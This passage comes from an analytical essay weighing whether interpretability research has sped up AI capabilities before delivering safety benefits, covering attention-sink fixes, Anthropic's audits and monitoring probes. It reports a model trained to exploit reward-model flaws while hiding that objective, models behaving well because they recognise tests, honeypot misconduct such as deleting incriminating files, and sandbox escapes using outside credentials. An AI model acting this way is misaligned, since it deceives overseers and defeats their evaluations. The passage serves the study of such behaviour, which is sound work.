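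Other developers adopted the term. Xiaomi used it in MiMo-V2-Flash, where most layers see only a window of recent text. The first token soon falls outside that window, so heads in those layers cannot use it as a sink. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the term "dramatically" improved models of this kind, which matched or beat models with full attention in every layer. DeepSeek (2026) used the term in both versions of DeepSeek-V4, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its account of the design does not compare the models with and without it.

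MiniMax got a less encouraging result when it tested a learned sink in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the sink absorbed a lot of attention in some heads but did not fully replace the first token. Scores did not improve consistently, so MiniMax left it out. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests a reason for such partial effects. The sink term in gpt-oss has no value attached, unlike the extra key in the GPT-2 experiment, so a head cannot use it to add a constant to its output. The researchers suspect that gpt-oss still relies on massive activations for that.

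### Gated attention

The best measurements come from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen team compared more than 30 variants of attention. The variant that performed best multiplies each head's output by a gate, which is a number or list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another model with such gates, shows how they relate to the learned term. Let *Z* be the usual softmax denominator and *u* the number from which the model computes the gate, *g* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ). Then

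$$g \cdot \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{Z} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{Z + e^{-u} Z}$$

So a gate is equivalent to an extra term in the denominator that changes with the current token and grows with *Z*. In the four-token example, a gate of 0.026 has the same effect as adding *e*⁵. With 1,000 tokens, the gate still cuts the output to 2.6%, whereas adding *e*⁵ would leave the tokens 87% of the attention. Step 3.5 Flash's developers found that gates consistently performed better than fixed sinks.

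Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, on 400 billion tokens of text. The table gives some of their results. "Largest activation" is an average over the layers.

| Change to attention | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Gate on each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
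| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values instead | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The best gate nearly eliminated the sink, lowered perplexity by 0.265 and raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8. The roughly 200 million parameters it added do not explain the gain, because extra components with 400 million parameters lowered perplexity by only 0.06. A simpler version with a single gate per head added 1.6 million parameters and did almost as well.

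However, removing the sink cannot account for all of the improvement, since a gate that stayed above 0.5 left the sink almost untouched and still produced nearly half of the gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate letting a head compute more. The gate sits between two matrices, one that computes the head's values and one that is applied to its output. Without the gate, the two amount to a single, rather limited matrix.

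Gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, training at a high learning rate failed without gates and succeeded with them. Smaller activations may be part of the reason, since low-precision arithmetic handles very large numbers badly. But clipping large values didn't prevent the failure, so attention sinks again don't fully explain the benefit of gates.

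The largest difference appeared on long texts. The team trained an ordinary model and a gated one on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and at that length the two scored about the same on RULER, a test of long-context ability. After the team used a standard technique to extend the limit to 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model scored 31.7 at the new length and the gated one scored 58.8. Qiu and colleagues guess that the extension disrupts the sink, which the ordinary model depends on, but they offer no rigorous explanation.

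Alibaba used the gate in the full-attention layers of Qwen3-Next. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses the gate in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the rest. They could not reproduce the published effect, but their models had about a million parameters, some 15,000 times fewer than Qwen's. They also found that sinks, massive activations and the tendency to overlook parts of a long text changed independently. Removing sinks therefore might not help a model find a fact in the middle of a long document.

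*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that weakening attention sinks moderately improved results but eliminating them made models worse. Perhaps attention heads still need some way to do nothing, so removing the sink hurts performance unless something replaces it.

### Designed from the finding, or explained afterwards

StreamingLLM and register tokens clearly came from studying models' internals. In each case, researchers saw a strange pattern, tested an explanation for it, and built the fix that the explanation implied.

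The learned softmax term also comes from the finding, since OpenAI cited the earlier work and the term does what that work recommended. But developers seem to have kept it because it scored well. Xiaomi based its choice on what its team observed, and its report describes the theory of sinks as still an active research area. MiniMax understood the same theory but decided against the term after running its own trial.

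The Qwen team found that its gate worked before investigating why. The team was studying a more complicated design, in which each head used gates to choose among several sets of weights. The improvement remained when they reduced the choice to a single set, which left only the gate. They then tried gates in different places and found which worked best. They formed and tested the hypothesis that the gate would reduce attention sinks only later, when they asked why it worked.

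Yet two years earlier, Bondarenko's group had designed a gate for attention based on an explanation of what heads were doing. They mainly wanted to make quantisation easier, and they tested the gate on models such as BERT, an older kind of language model. Qiu and colleagues cite this as the work closest to their own. The explanation had led Bondarenko's group to the right kind of change, but it took large trials to show that the change was worth making in a modern language model, and those trials might have found it without the explanation.

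This case meets the tests of origin and survival better than the counterfactual test. At least three groups found the behaviour in 2023, so no single group brought the discovery forward by much. But all three found it by examining activations or attention patterns, and without such work developers might not have learned of it until Qwen's experiments in 2025.

### Whether this is interpretability research

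Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis, so he counts the work on attention sinks. He argues that sustained study of attention, including sinks and extreme values, has led to many fundamental improvements. He thinks anyone who says that work stops being interpretability once it turns to improving the model has defined the field too narrowly.

Other people reserve the word "interpretability" for reverse engineering the algorithms a network has learned. Little of the work that led to the changes meets that standard. Xiao and colleagues looked at average attention, replaced four tokens with line breaks and reasoned about a well-known formula. They did not work out which weights create a sink or what causes a head to use it.

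Researchers have since begun to do so, but only after the remedies were in use. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), which appeared eight months after gpt-oss, traces the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model to particular parts of the attention calculation. One of these parts is a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, and setting it to zero greatly weakens the sink. Many newer models have no such constant, so their sinks must arise in some other way.

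The broader definition seems reasonable, because Xiao and colleagues explained a model's behaviour from its internal workings and their explanation led to a correct prediction. But anyone who uses it to count the study of attention sinks as a success of interpretability also has to count the study as interpretability that raised capabilities.

The narrower definition matters more for decisions about publishing. Xiao and colleagues worked on efficiency, Bondarenko's group on quantisation, and the Qwen team on better language models. None of them was doing safety research, and their discoveries would have appeared even if every safety researcher had kept their findings private. The case is therefore good evidence that understanding a model's internals can improve it, but not that safety-motivated interpretability has sped up AI capabilities.

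### What sinks mean for the gap argument

Olah's argument depends on the premise that interpretability speeds up capabilities only by making principled design competitive. Attention sinks are a counterexample. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so one learned term per head adds 2,304 parameters to a model with 117 billion. Ordinary training determined the values of all the parameters, including the new ones. Nobody had to design a language model from an understanding of how such models work, and that approach became no more competitive with training at scale.

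Here the change came directly from the finding, and experimenters only had to decide whether to keep it. This is a different worry from the one that findings help experimenters narrow their search.

The gains from such changes are hard to express in compute, but a rough estimate is possible for Qwen's gate. An early and influential study of scaling found that loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05. If that held here, the compute-equivalent gain would be

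$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{without gate}}}{L_{\text{with gate}}}\right)^{20}$$

where *L* is the loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity. For the 15-billion-parameter models in the table, this gives about 1.7. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where perplexity fell only from 6.18 to 6.13 and the gate added no parameters overall, it gives about 1.1. The exponent may well be different for modern models, so these figures are only an indication of size. They also leave out the benefits for stability and long texts. For comparison, Patel and Han's figure for all design advances in small models was 24% a year.

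A gain of between 10% and 70% from one small component would be useful, though tiny compared with the gain from the transformer. But that gain comes from the change that the Qwen team found by trial and error. There is a better case that the learned softmax term came from understanding, but developers have published much less evidence of a gain from it, and that evidence conflicts.

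## Whether safety uses have arrived first

By the time OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, a finding about the internals of language models had changed the design of a widely used model. Olah's claim is about whether safety benefits come before capability gains, so we also need to know what interpretability had done for safety by then.

Interpretability research can benefit safety in several ways. Researchers may learn something relevant to safety, though that knowledge protects people only once someone acts on it. Developers may put a tool into regular use, or a company may hold back a model or make some other decision differently because of what the tool found.

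A success also means less if researchers could have got the same result without looking inside the model. Charbel-Raphaël argued in 2023 that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. The alternative is black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

### A planted objective

In March 2025, Anthropic played a version of Olah's auditing game with a language model. One group of researchers trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the networks that score responses during training. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The group then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal that it did so. The model ended up doing whatever the documents said would score well, including things its training had never rewarded.

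Four other teams looked for the problem without knowing what it was. The three that had the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Amodei writes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

The three teams' success may have come from their access to internals, but they also had the invented documents, which more or less reveal the objective to anyone who finds them. Only one team lacked both, so nobody can say which kind of access made the difference. The researchers also found a way to expose the objective without reading any activations, by having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training in concealment worked less well.

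The game therefore showed that auditors can find a planted objective in a modern language model, and that interpretability tools can help them, though the tools may not be necessary.

### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Six months later, Anthropic used similar tools on a model it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes 100 honeypots, invented situations that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all of them, but in more than 80% its output also included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

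The researchers wanted to know whether the model would have behaved just as well without that suspicion. They compared an early version with the final one and found sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on such tests, including one for fake or suspicious content. They also subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, for instance "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". These methods, along with some features found by other means, gave them 14 vectors, which they suppressed one at a time while the model ran.

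| Test | Misconduct by Sonnet 4.5 | With a vector suppressed | Misconduct by Sonnet 4, an earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Chances to commit financial crimes | 0% | 0% | not reported |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing ten random features had a smaller effect on these mentions and caused no misconduct, so disturbing the model is not enough by itself to make it misbehave. However, most of the 14 vectors produced misconduct rates of 5% or less. Because the highest rate was selected from 14 results, repeating the experiment with that vector would probably give a somewhat lower rate.

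Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it still behaved roughly as well as earlier models or better when this recognition was suppressed. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* goes further, describing the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test and crediting interpretability researchers with repairing a test that had stopped measuring alignment.

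The system card is more cautious about the model's motives, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles. Suppressing a vector may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one case the altered model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually precedes such an act. When the researchers did not alter an earlier version of the model, the features predicted its misconduct only weakly.

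Readers of the transcripts could see that the model suspected a test, but not how it would behave if it didn't. A realistic enough test would show that, and Anthropic says it needs such tests before it can be confident about behaviour in the real world. But they are hard to build for a model that is good at spotting them. This is probably the best public example of a safety question that developers could answer by examining a model's internals and had no easy way to answer with black-box methods.

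The audit changed how much Anthropic claimed for its tests but apparently not what the company did, since it released the model. Anthropic recommended making such audits a standard part of safety testing before release.

### Internal evidence in later assessments

Anthropic has continued to use such audits. In the spring of 2026, it introduced a 24-hour period of testing for Claude Mythos Preview before its staff could use the model as an agent. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card, a team that included interpretability researchers ran about twelve assessments and found no coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic found the most concerning behaviours only later, by monitoring its staff's ordinary use of the model. The testing period was short, and the behavioural assessments had missed these behaviours too.

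The internal methods had become more extensive by then. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same site, lists strategic manipulation, bypassing security and avoiding suspicion among the features found in the model with a sparse autoencoder. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, explains that Anthropic also searched the activations for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but had not said so.

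In August 2026, Anthropic again revised its view because of how models behaved. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the change, gives four reasons for thinking that the company's models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone knowing. Three concern its experience with earlier models and the way it trains them. Evidence from model internals could contribute at most to the fourth, the alignment assessment, which also uses behavioural tests.

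The problem the researchers measured in Sonnet 4.5 has since grown. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

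In the same release, Anthropic reports running more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If the newer model more often suspects it is being tested, some of that improvement might not carry over to real use. Anthropic names interpretability as one source of evidence about its models, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

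At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model. An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* reports that the company wanted more time to improve its protections, and that its own AI models had found more than 18,000 security flaws in its infrastructure. An audit of a model's internals might one day lead to such a decision, but the reason Anthropic gave was computer security.

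### Probes as monitors

Probes come closest to being a safety tool in everyday use. A developer can run one on every conversation, because it reads activations the model already computes.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested whether activation probes could detect conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probes were trained on artificial examples and evaluated on several sets of real ones. On average, they ranked a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 91% of the time. Medium-sized language models, a black-box method that used only the text, were about as accurate, but the probes took far less computation.

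Using little compute matters because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and that a probe catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 10,089 conversations, of which only about one in 112 is dangerous. That is too many false alarms to justify blocking users, but a slower, more accurate monitor then has to check only about 1% of the traffic.

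Google now runs probes on publicly available versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes research on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed these probes. Earlier probe designs trained on short conversations often failed on long ones. Pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text gave the best balance of accuracy and cost.

These probes are designed to detect misuse by people. Researchers have also built probes for deception by the model itself, which Soares and Lucius worry about most, but have mostly tested them on deception the researchers staged. All of these probes, like Goodfire's probes for hallucination, require very little understanding of the model.

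### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In the same month as Anthropic's auditing game, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a practical task on which autoencoders should do well, and chose detecting whether a user means harm. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's refusals. The researchers reasoned that a classifier using a few readable features would be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

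They took activations from Gemma 2 9B, trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples, and held two jailbreaks out for the final test. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on those. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features fit the data and handled new examples of the same sort, but it did distinctly worse on the final test. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information the task required.

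The autoencoder did have one success, as its features helped the team find and correct trivial differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether they ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could expose faults in data about as well. The same researchers recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they had built a strong enough alternative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9% of those features.

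All this counts against one tool, and much less against looking inside models, because the linear probe that won DeepMind's contest reads activations too.

Smith and colleagues responded by giving autoencoder research a lower priority. Late in 2025, their team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse engineering networks in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers now pick a task that would show real progress towards safety, such as extracting a hidden goal from a model, and try the simplest methods first. These include black-box methods such as changing the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning. The team still values autoencoders for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. When researchers already know what they are looking for, it recommends building a dataset for that instead.

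DeepMind treats the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a model for this approach. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside Sonnet. According to DeepMind, the vector that worked best came from a single pair of prompts, and years of work on autoencoders had not produced a better one.

The audit also supports Greenblatt's view that some safety benefits need much less understanding than Lucius expected. A vector that represents "this is a test" helps an auditor without suggesting a better architecture. But nobody has shown that such tools can rule out deception, the benefit Lucius had in mind.

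*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability against black-box methods at all, because research can win that comparison without explaining anything. The objection is strong if understanding is useful only when it is nearly complete, since a field that drops every project without early results would never reach that point. DeepMind answers that long-term progress usually breaks down into smaller steps that researchers can test, and that basic science without clear milestones feels like "fumbling in the dark".

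### What interpretability cannot guarantee

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had already lowered his expectations publicly in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to check a superintelligent system, with or without interpretability. An auditor who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed one, and proving that none exists seems extremely hard. He also thinks that people who put all their hope in interpretability hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability would also fail.

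He still wants developers to use it as one layer of defence among several. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, sums up the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill in the gaps. The arithmetic of layers shows why this could be worthwhile. If a check on the text misses a share $m_1$ of dangerous cases and a check on activations misses a share $m_2$, and the misses are unrelated, then the share that gets past both is

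$$m_1 \times m_2$$

If two checks each miss 20% of cases, and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same cases, 20% still get through. So an interpretability tool that is no more accurate than a black-box method can still help a lot if it misses different cases. Most of these experiments compare the two only on accuracy, so they don't measure this benefit.

Dan Hendrycks, who had challenged people to name a capability advance that came from interpretability, is equally critical of its safety record. He and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that more than a decade of effort has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. Some of their examples are strong evidence against the field. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's decision, but a 2020 paper found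 that the maps hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and its explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that if a short explanation did cover everything, the model itself could probably be far smaller and more efficient. Lucius expects deep understanding to raise capabilities for a similar reason, but Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that such understanding is unlikely to come.

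Their target is narrower than it first appears, because they recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. The vectors in the Sonnet 4.5 audit and the probes on Gemini are much like this. The best safety result came four months after their article, from the sort of method they had recommended. It required access to the model's internals but not a circuit-by-circuit explanation of the model.

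### The order of arrival

The table puts the main cases for safety and for capabilities in order of date.

| Date | Case | Helped | Form of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Repairs to AlexNet's early layers | Capabilities | Design change |
| 2016 | Checkerboard fix for image generators | Capabilities | Design change |
| March 2022 | Account of induction heads | Both, potentially | Knowledge |
| December 2022 | H3, designed with induction heads in mind | Capabilities | Experimental design |
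| September 2023 | StreamingLLM, based on attention sinks | Capabilities | Tool |
| December 2023 | Mamba and StripedHyena, successors of H3 | Capabilities | Models that others could use |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's auditing game | Safety | Knowledge |
| August 2025 | Learned softmax term in gpt-oss | Capabilities | Design change in a widely used model |
| September 2025 | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safety | Tool in use before release |
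| January 2026 | Google's report on probes for Gemini | Safety | Tool in continuous use |
| Spring 2026 | Testing of Mythos Preview before internal use | Safety | Formal part of a decision |

There is no clear order between safety and capabilities uses of interpretability knowledge, because the same finding can serve both. Olah already counted some returns in 2019. Researchers explained induction heads for safety purposes, and others later used that explanation to design H3.

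Interpretability research was put to practical use for capabilities before it was for safety. Among language models, the gap was about two years, from StreamingLLM and StripedHyena in 2023 to the Sonnet 4.5 audit in 2025. If image classifiers count, it was about twelve years. Excluding research unrelated to safety removes the AlexNet and attention-sink examples, but the research that led from induction heads to Mamba still came before any audit of a released model.

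The difference is widest in how interpretability has affected decisions. Since 2013, designers have changed architectures because of what they saw inside a network. In safety, interpretability has had a formal part in deciding whether Anthropic's staff may use a model, but no developer has publicly said that what it found inside a model led it to stop, delay or retrain one it meant to release. Persona vectors and Goodfire's work on training data might lead to such decisions, but the published results so far come from experiments.

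This order fits poorly with Olah's claim but doesn't refute it, since he spoke of significant returns and of accelerating capabilities. Most of the early capability cases brought small gains that people might soon have found anyway. There was also less for safety tools to find in 2022. A deception detector has nothing to detect until a model deceives, whereas a new component can improve even a weak model. DeepMind points out that the Sonnet 4.5 audit needed a model that recognised tests and behaved differently as a result, and earlier models showed little of that.

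The public record is also incomplete. Nearly all the safety successes are developers' reports on their own models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of another Anthropic assessment, adds that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they judged, so they may have shared its blind spots. Companies have strong reasons to publicise safety audits and to keep profitable design ideas secret, so the record is probably missing more capability uses than safety uses. The true order would then be less favourable to Olah's view. But a company that dropped a model after an alarming audit might not announce that either.

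In 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In 2026, the assessments of Mythos Preview missed its most concerning behaviours.

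## When the concern would become live, and what researchers could do

When Olah made his argument in 2019, he said he would be more cautious if additional interpretability work were accelerating capabilities, but he did not say how anyone would notice. Any of four developments would be reasonable grounds for thinking this had happened: an interpretability finding produces a measured gain in a leading model, companies move interpretability staff onto performance, companies keep findings secret to stay ahead, or the extra cost of building readable models falls sharply.

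### A measured gain

The most direct evidence would come from a developer who traced a design change to a finding about a model's internals, then trained the same model with and without the change (an ablation). No developer is known to have published both the origin of such a change and the ablation results for a frontier model.

The work on attention sinks comes close to making the concern live. The learned softmax term came from an interpretability finding, but the published evidence of a gain from it is thin and conflicting. The gain from the Qwen team's gate is well measured, although the team found the gate by trial and error.

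The size of a gain matters too. If current methods become *r* times as efficient each year, a change with a compute-equivalent gain of *g* is worth

$$T = \frac{\log g}{\log r} \quad \text{years}$$

of ordinary progress. At Epoch AI's best estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement, a gain of 1.1 is worth about two weeks and a gain of 2 is worth about three and a half months. Epoch's range for *r* is wide, from 2 to 50, so the gain of 2 could be worth anything from two months to a year. These figures also assume that nobody else would have found the change. Even so, a traced and ablated gain of 2 in a frontier model would be a good reason for the caution Olah described, and a gain of 1.1 probably would not.

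### Staff and secrets

Some people already sell interpretability as a way to improve models. Goodfire, on its sales page *Large Language Models*, offers to use an understanding of a model to correct its faults and improve its performance without retraining it from scratch. An anonymous group called interpret ai wants to apply interpretability to capabilities research, including how best to merge models.

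It is less clear how much of this happens in practice. In an online argument about Goodfire, one person said that the customer projects they had seen did not involve training models on interpretability signals, and that intentional design was a research direction rather than the company's main business. McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, confirmed this. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, said in Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop* that much of the company's work on adapting customers' models still uses traditional training techniques, though he hopes to replace these with intentional design over time.

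Outsiders can mostly only guess how much pressure interpretability teams at the large AI companies face to help improve models. In 2023, people discussing Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about Anthropic's interpretability team. One thought the team must feel substantial pressure to produce work that excited its colleagues, and that better models would excite them most. Another expected the team to choose its own research almost freely, with the company influencing it mainly through hiring and culture. Neither offered inside evidence. A formal transfer of interpretability staff to a team that trains models would be much better evidence than either argument, but a company doesn't have to announce one.

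There is one first-hand account of withholding research. McGrath told Cognitive Revolution in early 2026 that Goodfire was being more "cagey" than he found comfortable as a scientist, for both commercial and safety reasons. For safety, he wanted the company to be able to back out of a promising method. If it published every step except the last, and then discovered that the last step was dangerous, others could still complete the method.

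This meets the third sign only in part, because McGrath did not say how much of the secrecy was commercial or whether the withheld work made models more capable. The sign is also hard to use because companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so a valuable interpretability finding would probably go unpublished too. One person who had never worked at such a company expected successful results to become public after about six months anyway. If so, outsiders would still learn of an acceleration, after a delay.

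### Whether ordinary models are already readable

The fourth sign has changed the most. By July 2026, the best estimate was that a model with readable features needed about ten times as much training compute as an ordinary one. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had worked with Olah at OpenAI, published an essay arguing that ordinary networks are mostly readable already. If he is right, developers may be able to get readable neurons without losing any efficiency.

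One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as a standard case of a network packing unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model, put the figure near 90%, though it counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately.

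The 70% figure comes from a sample of 500 neurons, so chance could shift it by only about four percentage points either way. A different definition of "one main meaning" could change it much more. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks the definition is too loose and says several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. The blogger thezvi also warns, in *I Can See Everything*, that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

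Even if the figures are right, they describe what neurons respond to, not how they work together. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is also active. A designer would also need to know how such combinations work. The essay is therefore more informative about the cost of reading a model than about the cost of designing one, and nobody has yet shown that it led to a better model.

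### Costlier experiments

Two trends could change how soon these signs appear. One is the rising cost of training. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that developers would look to interpretability for ideas as trial and error became more expensive, and simple arithmetic shows why.

Suppose an interpretability finding lets a developer skip 40 trials that would have failed. The finding saves $2 million if each trial costs $50,000, and $200 million if each costs $5 million. An interpretability team that costs $20 million a year is a bad investment in the first case and an excellent one in the second, although it made the same finding in both. McGrath makes a related complaint in Goodfire's essay on intentional design, where he calls training "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket".

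But a larger final run does not by itself make each trial more expensive, because developers test most ideas on small models, and a trial of a fixed size gets cheaper as hardware improves. The argument applies mainly to ideas that show their value only at scale, as the transformer largely did. To test those, a developer has to choose between an expensive large trial and an unreliable small one.

Interpretability researchers face the same problem. A finding may suggest a promising component, but someone still has to train a large model to see whether it helps, as happened with gates on attention. Rising costs make it more valuable to know which trials to skip, but also harder to confirm that an interpretability idea works. On balance, this trend probably brings the date forward, though by less than the commenter's argument implies.

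### Agents that do research

AI agents now do a growing share of AI research. They can run blind searches, which would keep principled design lagging behind search, or help people understand models, which would help principled design catch up. Which effect is larger depends partly on the resources each kind of work requires.

Automation would help interpretability more than capabilities research if capabilities research spends mostly on computing and interpretability mostly on labour. In a hypothetical example, two tasks each cost $100. Testing a new architecture takes $90 of computing and $10 of labour, while explaining a group of neurons takes $10 of computing and $90 of labour. If agents make labour ten times cheaper, the architecture test still costs $91, but the explanation costs only $19.

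Other kinds of search need little compute. An agent can test hundreds of text-filtering rules on a small model. Agents may also learn to choose better trials from past results without explaining anything. Data has been a large source of recent progress, so such searches could outweigh the advantage to interpretability.

Cammarata's work suggests that agents make models easier to read, but it doesn't show how much easier, since both his tools and his standard for a readable neuron changed after 2023. McGrath expects automated interpreters to become very capable, and his hope of checking models with different tools from those used to train them depends largely on that expectation. Neither case shows whether the agents' understanding has made models more capable, or whether more blind trial and error would have achieved as much.

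Mckernon and Shovelain's *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* raised a more serious possibility in 2023, shortly after researchers used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. If a model could explain its own neurons and also write good code, it might improve itself quickly. Mckernon and Shovelain therefore thought it was much safer to make models understandable to people than to AI. One reader agreed but suspected that it might already be too late to avoid making them understandable to AI.

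Olah expected that if principled design won, developers would get into the habit of understanding their models. But an agent that finds and repairs a flaw in a model's internals could raise capabilities without any person learning why. Interpretability would then have sped up capabilities while giving the field little of the understanding that was supposed to make up for the speedup.

### What to publish, and to whom

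*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* gives several reasons to publish openly. If alignment is hard enough to need many people, they need to see one another's work. Newcomers benefit most, because they seldom receive private drafts. Papers also help researchers get jobs and make academics aware of the field. And researchers tend to check their results more carefully when they know they will publish them.

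Hobbhahn and Chan thought these reasons were enough unless a publication advanced capabilities more than alignment. They also mentioned two smaller dangers unrelated to capabilities. A company might train its models against a published test for deception, which could leave them honest only in the ways the test measures, so researchers should keep some tests unpublished. Future models might also read about how people examine them, which seemed less pressing in 2023 than it does now that models often recognise tests.

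Their main proposal was differential publishing, in which the audience depends on the likely balance of benefit and harm. They described four levels:

| Where the finding goes | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|
| A private document | A few people whom the researchers trust |
| A forum about AI alignment | Anyone, but with a high share of readers who care about alignment |
| A public preprint | Academics and engineers generally |
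| A major conference | A wider and more varied audience |

Researchers would first share work with high capabilities potential with a small number of trusted people and organisations, at the top of the table, while low-risk work could go straight to the bottom. Hobbhahn and Chan argued that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar problems. A bigger audience brings vaguer benefits, such as a larger field, or personal ones, such as citations, but also more readers who mainly want stronger models. Because nobody can take a finding back once it is online, they recommended being cautious by default and asking someone more senior when in doubt.

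The levels are less separate than the table suggests, because anyone can read an alignment forum and a popular post can spread widely. Nanda's study of how a small transformer learned modular addition circulated widely among academics after his Twitter posts about it went viral. In practice, the only large step is from the private document to any of the other levels.

### Closed networks and the costs of secrecy

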